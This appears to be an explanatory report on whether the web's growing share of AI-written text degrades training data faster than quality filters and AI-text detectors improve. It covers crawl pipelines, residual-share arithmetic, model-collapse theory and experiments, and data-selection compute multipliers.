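# Forecasting whether web data degrades faster than AI models learn to filter it

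## What is being compared, and how to measure it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text on the public web. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a growing share of that text has come from language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages a crawler could reach in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised, up from almost none before 2022. But developers discard most web text before training, and their tools for choosing what to keep are also improving. The forecasting question is whether the web is getting worse as a source of training text faster than these filters are getting better.

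In this report, AI-written text means text that a language model generated or substantially revised. This includes a blog post that a person drafted and a chatbot rewrote, but not one that a chatbot only spell-checked.

### From web page to training text

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Each snapshot, or crawl, holds around two billion pages; the August 2026 crawl had 2.14 billion, according to Common Crawl. Its software mostly misses pages behind a paywall or a login. The archive stores raw page code, in which the text is mixed with menus, cookie notices and advertisements.

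Text extraction strips menus and boilerplate from web pages, and how well it does this affects the performance of models trained on the text. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues built an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. (A token is the unit in which developers count training text, roughly three quarters of an English word.) They trained identical small models on Common Crawl's ready-made text files and on text they extracted themselves from the page code. The model trained on their own extraction did clearly better, because the ready-made files kept too much menu text and boilerplate.

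*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports document counts for several stages of its data pipeline. The pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls, the last from December 2024. Simple rules removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of copies and near-copies, cut the pool to 9.7 billion, partly because crawlers revisit the same sites. A quality filter, which is a rule or classifier, then kept or dropped each page based on its estimated usefulness for training. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start, and 4.5 trillion tokens of web text. Other pipelines also remove most documents. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), for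 example, reduced 248.4 billion documents to 23.6 billion.

Finally, developers use the surviving text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model adjusts its internal parameters to predict each token from the ones before it. Companies with closed models often treat their recipes as trade secrets, so the public evidence on filtering comes mainly from open projects like these.

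### Three kinds of decline

The word "degradation" runs together three changes that need not happen at the same time.

One change is a rise in the share of AI-written pages. Most of the public argument is about this change, and it is the easiest to measure.

Degradation can also mean a fall in the quality of pages, whoever wrote them. Bad pages are much older than chatbots. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all their crawls at once, about a tenth of one 2013 crawl survived. They trained one model on that tenth and another on text from the discarded nine tenths, and the surviving text was worse for training. When they inspected it, they found more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text than in the discarded text.

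The remaining change is a loss of access to human-written pages. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask particular crawlers to stay away. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid access to websites, summarises an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 domains behind three widely used training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of tokens in those datasets that came from pages restricting AI crawlers rose from almost nothing to more than 5%. Among tokens from the most actively maintained domains, it rose to more than a quarter. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that refusals of several AI crawlers kept rising after the crawlers launched. Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so the loss falls on the collectors who comply.

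Each change calls for a different remedy. A perfect detector of AI writing would not remove the keyword lists of 2013, and no filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. A rising share of AI-written pages harms training only to the extent that those pages are worse to train on than the human pages beside them, and whether they are worse is a disputed empirical question.

### Judging quality and judging authorship

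"Filtering" is similarly ambiguous. A quality filter estimates whether a page is useful for training, while an AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote it. The detector may be a classifier or a suitably prompted language model. Progress on one task does not necessarily bring progress on the other.

Penedo and colleagues built a well-known quality filter by having a language model, Llama 3 70B, score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the scores and ran it over their whole dataset. Neither step used information about who or what wrote a page. Pages that scored 3 or more came to 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. A small model trained on these pages got 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 33% for the same model trained on the unselected dataset.

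Some filters can favour machine-written text. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of selecting pages and got the best results from a simple word-pattern classifier that kept the top 10%. The classifier was trained to tell ordinary web pages from two sets of good examples, which were popular posts from a Reddit forum for plain explanations and a collection of instructions called OpenHermes 2.5. Because OpenHermes 2.5 is synthetic, as *Gaperon* (2025) notes, the classifier learned to favour pages that partly resemble a language model's output. *Olmo 3* used the same two sets and added chatbot conversations. *DataComp-LM* also found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for picking training text, so "quality" here means whatever raises a model's test scores.

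These filters also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reformatted documents to look like Wikipedia articles and found that this would reverse the educational filter's decision for about 7% of them, letting in pages it would otherwise have excluded. Language models can easily produce this tidy, encyclopedic formatting. Text can also look polished without making sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that the finished FineWeb dataset contains a page of random word-chain gibberish generated to trap crawlers.

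### Stock and flow

An estimate of how much of the web is AI-written can measure the stock, meaning every page in a crawl whatever its age, or the flow, meaning recently published pages. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) uses 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. About one in ten pages in the July 2026 crawl showed signs of AI authorship, but the share was 35% among pages in that crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used another method and also found 35% for newly published websites. Most of the web predates the models, so an average over all pages understates AI's share of new writing (The Next Web, 2026).

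The 24% from Visokay and colleagues is also a stock figure. It is higher than Pew's, probably in part because they correct for the pages their detectors miss and leave out pages with very little text.

Flow is the harder of the two to measure. Only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples carried a publication date, and those pages are not a random subset of the web. Common Crawl also counts new addresses. *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 668 million of them among 2.16 billion pages, and *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists only 479 million among 2.10 billion. These counts are a poor substitute for publication dates because Common Crawl treats an address as new the first time its crawler visits, even if the page there is fifteen years old.

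The stock is the relevant measure for a developer who trains on the latest crawl. For one who wants text about this year's events, the relevant figure is close to the flow. A developer content with old text can avoid most of the problem. The pool that Li and colleagues assembled holds 240 trillion tokens, all from crawls made before 2023, but a model trained only on that text would know nothing of what happened afterwards.

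### The residual share

A short formula relates the spread of AI-written text to the accuracy of detection. Suppose a developer runs a detector on a collection of pages and deletes every page it flags. Let *s* be the share of pages that are AI-written before filtering, *d* the share of AI-written pages that the detector flags (its sensitivity), and *f* the share of human-written pages that it flags by mistake (its false positive rate). The detector's miss rate is then 1 − *d*.

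Two groups of pages survive. The AI-written pages that the detector missed make up *s*(1 − *d*) of the original collection, and the human-written pages that it left alone make up (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*). The residual share, the AI-written part of what remains, is therefore

residual share = *s*(1 − *d*) / [*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)]

The relation is easier to see in odds, meaning AI-written pages per human-written page. Dividing the first group of survivors by the second gives

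residual odds = *s*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*)

Among 1,000 pages with *s* = 0.24, a detector with *d* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.01 lets through 24 of the 240 AI-written pages and about 752 of the 760 human-written pages. The residual share is 24 out of 776, or about 3.1%.

If the false positive rate holds steady, filtering keeps pace only if the miss rate falls as fast as the odds of *s* rise, and those odds rise faster than *s* itself. If the AI-written share doubled from 24% to 48%, the odds would almost triple, from 0.32 to 0.92, and the miss rate would have to drop from 10% to about 3.4% to hold the residual share at 3.1%. If the miss rate stayed at 10%, the residual share would rise to about 8.5%.

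The false positive rate, *f*, has little effect on the residual share. Raising *f* tenfold in the example, to 10%, increases the residual share only from 3.1% to 3.4%, but the developer loses 76 human-written pages instead of about 8. A developer also can't set *d* and *f* independently, because a stricter threshold wrongly flags less human text but misses more machine text. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026) cites results for a detector called Binoculars on a standard benchmark, where cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% raised the miss rate from 20% to 27%. At *s* = 0.24, that change raises the residual share from 6.2% to 7.9%.

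The same arithmetic applies to quality filters if *d* and *f* are the shares of AI-written and human-written pages that the filter drops for any reason. If a collection is 24% AI-written, a filter that keeps the best 10% of each group leaves that share unchanged. If the filter instead kept 15% of the AI-written pages and 10% of the human-written ones, the share would rise to 32%, even though the filter would have dropped about 89% of all pages.

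The formula has no term for harm per page, so a residual share of 3% could severely damage a model or barely affect it.

It also ignores the human-written text lost to filtering, which matters more as that text becomes scarcer. He, Govindan and colleagues give the standard warning that when the target is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the items it flags. If 5% of sites were mostly AI-written, a detector with a 1% false positive rate and no misses would still be wrong about roughly one in six of the sites it flagged. Real web pages are also harder to classify than benchmark text. Visokay and colleagues set their detectors to a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text, yet their main one flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI-written text to find.

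Filtering also takes computing time and money. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 GPU-hours to run their educational filter over all 15 trillion tokens. The main detector that Visokay and colleagues used handled about 30 texts a second. At that rate, one copy would need more than two years to process a single monthly crawl. Running detection last, on the small fraction of pages that survive the less demanding steps, would considerably reduce the computing needed. But better detection can be expensive. He, Govindan and colleagues put the price of a commercial detector able to recognise the newest models' writing at over 300 times that of the open one they used.

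The forecasting question has three possible answers. The web may degrade faster than filters can compensate, as AI-written text spreads and human-written text is closed off. Filters may improve fast enough that developers extract better training text each year, even as the web gets worse. Or the difference in speed may matter little, because AI-written pages do limited harm when mixed with human-written ones and developers have other sources of text.

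## The case that degradation will outrun filtering

The forecast that the web will degrade faster than filters improve rests on model collapse, the progressive loss of accuracy and diversity when models train on the output of earlier models. In the loop that proponents describe, a language model imitates human writing imperfectly, people publish its output, and the next model trains on a mixture of that output and human writing. Whatever the first model missed is slightly rarer in the mixture, so the second model is more likely to miss it too. Unusual words and obscure facts disappear first, while average performance can still look stable, as Ott notes in *Context Collapse* (2025).

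Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known statement of this view in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, writing that indiscriminate training on generated text "causes irreversible defects in the resulting models". They also expected a "first mover advantage", because companies that crawled the web before chatbots hold text that latecomers cannot collect. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, a 2026 survey, puts the onset of collapse at "just a few generations" when each round of training gets too little fresh human data. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) adds that small, fixed shares of real data do not appear to be enough to stop it. If that is right, a filter that only keeps the share of generated text low will eventually fail.

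### The 2024 experiment

The experiment behind the claim was small even by 2024 standards. Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They then trained the next model on these continuations, which together made a dataset as large as the original. They ran the whole process five times with different random seeds.

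They scored each generation by its perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among for each next token, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without any original articles, performance fell, in the paper's words, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When every generation's training data included a random 10% of the original data, the degradation was minor.

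Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled but recognisable sentences about architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. A penalty on repeated phrases did not help and roughly doubled perplexity.

Two design choices made this test harsher than conditions on the web. In the main run, each generation's text replaced all earlier text. The models also generated text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random and so favours common phrasing from the start. The run with 10% real data already suggested the main counterargument, that a small amount of human text prevents much of the degradation.

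### Why rare material goes first

The mechanism does not depend on those choices. Suppose a word makes up one in every million tokens, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a new corpus of a million tokens. The word has about a 37% chance of never appearing, while a word ten times as common has about a 1 in 22,000 chance. If the next model trains only on the new corpus, neither it nor any later model can learn a word that is missing.

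Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested this account on trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and are simple enough that what they retain can be counted exactly. Models of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* lost four in five of their rarer words over twelve generations of training only on their own output. A calculation using only word frequencies and random sampling predicted the losses to within three percentage points at every generation.

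A bell curve shows the same process for continuous quantities. Fit a Gaussian to *n* samples, draw *n* new samples from the fitted curve, refit, and repeat. The standard estimate of variance averages the squared distances from the sample mean. That mean sits closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the estimate comes out low, on average by a factor of (1 − 1/*n*). Each generation starts from the previous one's shrunken curve, and after *k* generations the expected variance is

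(1 − 1/*n*)^*k* × the original variance

After 100 generations, about 37% is left with *n* = 100 and about 99% with *n* = 10,000. Even for a model trained on trillions of tokens, the relevant sample for a rare fact is the handful of passages that mention it.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias in the variance estimate, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability one, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The variance shrinks because the errors multiply. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original, so a long run of random factors that average one still drives a typical chain towards zero.

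### Whether a small share is enough

These chains contain no human data after the start, which nobody expects of the web. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that in a mix of human and synthetic data, a synthetic share of as little as 1% can be enough for collapse. Collapse here means that adding more training data stops improving the model, which is milder than a model degenerating into text about jackrabbits.

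Their proof concerns linear regression, where a model learns to predict a number from a list of *d* inputs. Part of the training data follows the true rule, and a share *p* follows a slightly wrong rule. With *n* training examples and plenty of them per input, the test error is approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

Here σ² is the random noise in the data, and *c*² measures how far the wrong rule is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error levels off at *p*²*c*².

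The 1% claim is true under these conditions, but the floor may be very low. At *p* = 0.01 it is one ten-thousandth of *c*². If σ² and *c*² are equal, a developer would need about 10,000 examples per input before the floor was as large as the ordinary error. Because the floor is proportional to *p*², filtering reduces it by a larger factor than it reduces the AI-written share. The detector in the previous section's example cut that share from 24% to 3.1%, which would lower the floor about sixtyfold, provided the pages it missed were no worse than the ones it caught.

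The claim also requires that *p* stay constant as the dataset grows and that the synthetic data remain just as inaccurate. Reweighting did not solve the problem in this setting, because with enough real data the best weight for the synthetic data approached zero. Developers would therefore have to know which data were synthetic. Larger models worsened the problem when the mismatch was large, unless they had more parameters than training examples.

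Evidence from language models is thinner. Dohmatob and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with stories from another such model. With a moderate share of synthetic stories, the models improved more slowly as the training set grew. The researchers expected the plateau to follow but did not observe it. The "real" stories also came from a language model, Mixtral, so the experiment compares model-written text with the output of a model trained on such text.

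### What keeping the old data changes

The best-known reply is that developers keep old web data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared training each generation only on the previous one's output ("replace") with keeping the original data and all later output in the pool ("accumulate"). Accumulating is closer to practice, since pipelines such as Olmo 3's pool many years of crawls.

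In linear regression the difference is stark. Let *E* be the error of the first model, trained on real data. Under replace, the error after *n* generations is *n* × *E*. Under accumulate, it is

*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times *E*. After 100 generations the error is 100 times the original in one case and 1.63 times in the other. The squares appear because the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives. Its noise therefore moves the fitted model by 1/*i* as much, and the squared error by 1/*i*² as much.

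Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on short children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated. Test loss rose with each generation when new synthetic data replaced the old data, and held steady or fell when it was added to the old data. The larger pool doesn't fully explain the difference, because models trained on an equally large pool with none of the original stories still got worse, though more slowly. In image models, error rose slowly even when data accumulated.

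This result is a strong answer to the prediction that models will become useless, but a weaker one to the worry that they will stop improving. The error stays bounded, but no human data arrives after the first round in this set-up, so the regression model never gets better than it was at the start. The result doesn't contradict the floor that Dohmatob and colleagues derived, which is also a bounded error. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "collapse", for which Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted at least four meanings in the literature.

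### When nobody can tell which samples are real

A real crawl collects new human text and new AI-written text together, unlabeled. Earlier theory on fresh data assumed either that developers discard old batches or that they can separate the two kinds of text. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, November 2026) drops both assumptions, again for a Gaussian.

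The process starts with a batch of real samples. In each round *t*, a new batch joins the pool. A share α_t of it comes from the current fitted curve and the remaining 1 − α_t from the true distribution. The statistician then refits the curve to the whole pool and treats every sample alike. Turgeman and Tirer proved that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when this sum, taken over all rounds, is infinite:

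Σ (1 − α_t) × n_b(t) / N_(t+1) = ∞

The new batch contains n_b(t) samples, and the pool contains N_(t+1) samples once the batch is added. The batch therefore makes up n_b(t)/N_(t+1) of the pool, and multiplying this fraction by 1 − α_t gives the share of the pool that is both new and real.

Suppose the fitted mean is off by one unit, the new batch makes up 10% of the pool, and 40% of the batch is real. The generated samples centre on the wrong mean, so they preserve the error. The real samples, which make up 4% of the pool, pull the mean towards the truth and reduce the error to 0.96 on average. Each round, on average, multiplies the old error by one minus the share of the pool that is new real data. Over many rounds, the product of these factors approaches zero if the shares add up to infinity, and a positive number if they don't.

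If all batches are the same size, a batch's weight in round *t* is roughly proportional to 1/*t*, because the pool keeps growing. Standard sums then give three cases.

- **A fixed α below 1.** The sum behaves like (1 − α) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. The curve converges even if 99% of every batch is generated.
- **1 − α_t = 1/log *t*.** The real share dwindles, reaching about 7% by round one million. The terms behave like 1/(*t* log *t*), whose sum is still infinite, so the curve converges, though at an absurdly slow pace: between rounds 1,000 and 1,000,000 the error inherited from the early rounds only halves.
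- **1 − α_t = 1/*t*.** The terms behave like 1/*t*², and their sum is finite. The error levels off above zero. Real samples keep arriving forever in this case, and their total number has no limit, but the pool grows too fast for them to correct it.

If no real samples arrive, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times its starting value, much as Gerstgrasser and colleagues found for regression.

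So a fixed share of human text, however small, prevents collapse in this model. But this result describes the limit of infinitely many rounds, and developers will train a few dozen generations at most, so the speed of convergence matters more in practice. That speed changes qualitatively when half of each new batch is AI-generated.

The error comes from ordinary sampling noise and from mistakes made in early rounds, which later generated samples keep repeating. The squared error from sampling noise shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* as the pool size *N* grows, while the squared error from early mistakes shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*^(2(1 − α)). When α is below one half, that exponent is above 1, so the early mistakes fade faster than the sampling noise and the overall error shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone. When α is above one half, the early mistakes fade more slowly than the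 noise and determine the overall rate.

| Generated share of each new batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| 25% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.4 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 32 times |
| 99% | about 10^15 times |

When less than half of each batch is generated, the generated data makes the pool less informative only by a constant factor. If a quarter of each batch is generated, the formulas imply that a large pool is about as informative as half as many real samples. A perfect detector would raise that to three quarters as many. When more than half is generated, the benefit of detection grows with the size of the pool. In Turgeman and Tirer's calculations, it reached about a thousandfold for a million samples with 90% to 95% of each batch generated. At such shares, the error also rose at first, by 25% at α = 0.9, before it fell.

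The threshold applies to each new batch rather than the whole pool, so the web's distance from it depends on what a developer adds each year.

### From bell curves to language models

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, derived the same one-half threshold for estimating the mean of almost any distribution, not just Gaussians. They also studied classification, where the usual method of choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the pooled data can stop improving altogether once more than half of each batch carries labels from earlier models. Other algorithms they constructed still reach the right answer at any level of contamination, given unlimited computation. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, extended the theory to many models that learn from one another. In regression and a broad family of related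 methods, errors stay under control as long as every model has a direct or indirect path back to reliable data.

None of these systems is a language model, and the most important difference is in the generated data. In the Gaussian model, generated samples are faithful draws from the latest fit, so they become harmless as the fit improves. In the regression model of Dohmatob and colleagues, the synthetic data stays equally wrong, so a fixed share of it leaves a permanent floor on the error, which doesn't happen in the Gaussian model. AI-written web pages probably fall somewhere between the two. Newer models are better, but people prompt them for particular purposes, developers tune them towards a house style, and no published page is a random draw from the distribution of human writing a model has learned. If that style persists from one generation of models to the next, a constant share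 of human data may not remove it.

Language-model experiments from 2026 support the case for slow degradation more than the case for dramatic collapse. Le repeated the OPT-125m test with random sampling and no human text in the prompts. When the model trained only on its own output, its perplexity on human text rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, so beam search did not cause the original result. With 10%, 30% or 50% fresh human text in each generation, perplexity levelled off at 68, 56 and 52 respectively, even under replace, the harsher regime. The 10% share stopped the decline but left the model clearly worse than at the start, which helps explain why some papers call a small share of human text insufficient while others say it prevents collapse.

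Some of the speed of collapse in other experiments comes from a software fault. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) trained eight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on their own output for three generations. When the sampling software used the same random seed for every text and every generation, seven of the models fell into repetition, with as few as 5% of the four-word sequences in their output distinct. When each text had its own seed, at least 98% of the sequences from those seven stayed distinct. Under this setup, five of the eight models drifted only slowly, but the other three still became incoherent within three generations, even though their diversity scores stayed high. Liu and Han also found signs of the shared-seed fault in the released data of a peer-reviewed collapse study that used a 27-billion-parameter model. Reports of very fast collapse therefore deserve some suspicion,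 but the fault does not explain every failure.

The variety of models writing on the web may do little to cancel out their individual errors. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) reports more than a thousand GPT-2 training runs, in which the share of synthetic text mattered far more than whether it came from one model or several. Using several models helped slightly when all the training text was synthetic and made no difference when half of it was.

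Wang also modelled contamination and cleaning as an epidemic in which text collections and models infect each other. Contamination persisted in all three scenarios, from optimistic to pessimistic, and the rate at which detectors remove synthetic text had the largest influence. The middle scenario bases that rate on 12% of platforms running detectors that catch 85% of synthetic text. By the model's formula, about 94% of platforms would have to run them for contamination to die out. These inputs are rough guesses, though, and persistent contamination does not necessarily mean that models keep getting worse.

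The theory's more vulnerable assumption is that facts do not change. Le simulated 2,000 fictional people, each living in a city, and let facts change between generations. When 40% of the people moved each generation and 30% of the training text was fresh, models that started from the previous generation's weights gave an outdated city for 21% of people, an error that an archive of old human writing cannot correct. Models trained only on fresh text did so for at most 3%.

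Language models may also reduce the supply of fresh text. People who can ask a chatbot have less reason to find things out and write them down, and what they do write may repeat the chatbot's answer. In Le's mathematical model, people rely on the chatbot more and more until it is no more worthwhile than doing their own research, and society ends up no better informed than before. That result assumes that research takes the same effort for everyone, and nobody has tested it on real users. Even so, Turgeman and Tirer's criterion takes the human share of each batch as given, so it gives no assurance if the use of language models reduces that share.

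## The case that filtering will stay ahead

People who build training corpora were discarding most of every crawl long before ChatGPT, because most of it was spam, duplicates and boilerplate. Li and colleagues collected 240 trillion tokens of pre-2023 web text and kept 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%, in their best training set, DCLM-Baseline. Corpus builders see AI-written junk as more of the kind of text they already know how to remove. The theory of model collapse, by contrast, mostly assumes that each model trains on whatever text earlier models left behind.

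As long as the good pages are still there, more junk mostly means more pages to sort. But a quality filter, like an AI-text detector, makes more mistakes as the amount of junk grows. If the number of bad pages per good page doubles, the filter has to halve the share of bad pages it lets through to keep the same mix. So this view also depends on filters improving at least as fast as web data worsens.

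### How a quality filter is built

Developers have a large language model score a sample of pages, then train a small classifier on those scores to rate the rest of the crawl, because running the large model on every page would cost far too much. Penedo and colleagues used this method to filter for educational pages, which produced the FineWeb-Edu dataset.

They asked Llama 3 70B to award points one criterion at a time, which worked better than the other scoring formats they tried. They also told it to look for grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour pages like research abstracts. The classifier that learned these scores consists of an embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear formula that turns those numbers into a score. Penedo and colleagues left the embedding model unchanged and fitted only the formula,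 using 410,000 of the scored pages. On the other 50,000, its choices matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%. (F1 is a kind of average of two shares: how many of the classifier's picks Llama had also picked, and how many of Llama's picks the classifier found.)

The pass mark is a separate decision. Lowering it from 3 points to 2 roughly quadruples the text kept, to 5.4 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

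Other teams have changed parts of this method. For German text, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B score 500,000 pages for coherence and information value as well as educational quality, and trained a small model for each criterion. Two smaller language models, with 27 and 32 billion parameters, were worse at scoring the pages. *MiniCPM4* (2025) replaced the embedding model with fastText, the simple word-pattern classifier that Li and colleagues also used, because it needs far less computation. Its examples of good text included textbook-style material that a language model had written.

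The recipe is also used at large scale. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 688-billion-parameter model, describes a classifier that learned from a larger teacher model and scored every document for educational value and difficulty. The company had 9.1 trillion tokens of English web text, much of it already filtered by others. It used 3.68 trillion in the first stage of training and only 0.22 trillion, chosen by stricter criteria, in the second. It set a separate pass mark for each subject, with lower marks where much of the knowledge is rare. The model trained on fewer tokens than its predecessor and scored higher across the board, although its architecture and other data had also changed.

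### From general rules to chosen targets

A compute multiplier measures progress in data selection. It is how many times more training compute a baseline dataset needs to match the result of a better-curated one.

RefinedWeb, a 2023 dataset, relied on hand-written rules and deduplication. Its pipeline kept about a tenth of the tokens when applied to the 240-trillion-token pool. Li and colleagues trained identical 7-billion-parameter models on RefinedWeb and three other open datasets. RefinedWeb scored 36.9 on their average of 22 tasks, against 34.2 to 35.3 for the others, even though two of the others also included sources such as Wikipedia. Further rules improved results only slightly. Penedo and colleagues compared more than 50 page statistics between a better and a worse version of the same crawl, and turned the most informative differences into 16 candidate rules. The best three, which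 target missing punctuation, repeated lines and very short lines, together removed 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

Learned filters produced larger gains. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu reached the same MMLU score as one trained on 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that exam. That is a multiplier of about eight, but only on MMLU. DCLM-Baseline kept the top 10% of documents that had passed RefinedWeb's rules. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion of its tokens beat one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, both on MMLU and on the 22-task average, which implies a multiplier of at least two. Li and colleagues' better-known figure, 6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B, compares models with different training recipes, so it does not isolate the effect of the data.

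NVIDIA combined several classifiers to sort pages into quality tiers for Nemotron-CC, a dataset it released at the end of 2024. Of the dataset's 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion are text that a language model rephrased. The model rephrased the lowest tier once and the highest in five styles.

Benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR) selects web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions instead of their general quality. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) took practice questions from ten standard benchmarks and ranked 10 million web pages by similarity to each question. They scored each page by its best rank for any question, trained a fastText classifier to predict which pages would score in the top tenth, and ran it over the whole pool. Using more than 500 trained models, they estimated how much compute it took to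 reach a given accuracy on the ten benchmarks when training on each dataset.

By 2026, language models were revising the filters. *MetaCurate* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) started with a blank filter for choosing recordings of coding agents at work. One language model proposed rules and scoring criteria, and another compared pairs of recordings and explained which would make the better training example. *MetaCurate* kept a revision only if it agreed with those comparisons more often than the current filter did, by more than the expected noise. The finished filter chose 1,000 of 17,220 recordings, and training on them raised a model's score on a test of fixing real software bugs from 53.9% to 56.5%. Training on all 17,220 gave 54.0%. On a second, smaller pool, training on the filter's choices gave 64.0%, compared with 61.7% for random selection, a gap not much larger than the variation between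 runs.

| Filter | What it kept | Gain over a named baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb rules (2023) | about 10% of raw tokens | 36.9 points against 34.2 to 35.3 for three other open datasets |
| FineWeb-Edu (June 2024) | 9% of FineWeb's tokens | about 8x over Matrix, on MMLU only |
| DCLM-Baseline (June 2024) | top 10% of documents | about 2.6x over RefinedWeb's rules |
| Nemotron-CC HQ (2024) | highest quality tier | about 1.7x over all of Nemotron-CC |
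| BETR (July 2025) | top 10% of tokens | 1.8x to 2.5x over DCLM-Baseline; 2.8x over Nemotron-CC HQ |
| MetaCurate (October 2026) | 1,000 of 17,220 coding recordings | 56.5% against 52.9% for random selection |

The multipliers for DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC HQ are calculated by dividing BETR's multipliers. BETR had a multiplier of 4.7 over no further filtering on both pools and 1.8 over DCLM-Baseline on the older pool, so DCLM-Baseline's multiplier over no further filtering on that pool is 4.7/1.8, or about 2.6.

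### Whether the gains add up to a yearly rate

Multipliers can be chained only if they use the same benchmarks, level of accuracy and pool of pages. Most of the table's entries don't meet these conditions, so multiplying them all together would give a meaninglessly large number. The comparisons by Mizrahi and colleagues do meet them. BETR's multiplier over DCLM-Baseline, which came 13 months earlier, is 1.8 to 2.5, or 1.7 to 2.3 a year. Its multiplier over RefinedWeb's rules, which came roughly two years earlier, is 4.7, or a little over 2 a year.

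A doubling every year is probably too high an estimate for general ability, because BETR chose pages that resembled the benchmarks used to evaluate it. Its multiplier over no filtering ranged from 10.4 on grade-school science questions to 1.8 on a test of resolving pronouns. Mizrahi and colleagues also tested the models on 39 other benchmarks, where the version of BETR aimed at the original ten scored 44.2 and DCLM-Baseline scored 46.3. On the original ten, DCLM-Baseline scored 64.8, a version of BETR aimed at the 39 scored 65.0, and the version aimed at the ten scored 66.5. So on the older pool, most of the year's progress came from choosing pages to match the test. On Nemotron-CC, the version aimed at other benchmarks kept somewhat more of its lead, scoring 66.6 against 65.9.

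The pool matters even more for the forecast. The pages that Li and colleagues pooled all predate 2023, so the multipliers measured on them show how well filters sort a web that people wrote. They are good evidence about keyword lists and cookie notices, and only indirect evidence about fluent AI-written articles. Supply is another limit, because the top tenth of Nemotron-CC comes to 630 billion tokens, and production models typically train on more than 15 trillion. (Larger training runs also favour looser filters.)

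MetaCurate does not extend the series because it selects coding sessions for fine-tuning and reports no compute multiplier. The evidence supports a two- to threefold gain from the first good learned filters and slower gains in general ability since then, though the later rate is less certain.

### Higher scores without better modelling

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, questions what these gains consist of. The researchers studied filters that learn to tell a small reference set of good text from ordinary web pages, and trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and more selective shares of a web corpus. As the filtering became stricter, accuracy on science questions generally rose, but the models' ability to predict the reference text itself improved at first and then got worse. With two of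 the reference sets, it ended up below that of a model trained on unfiltered pages.

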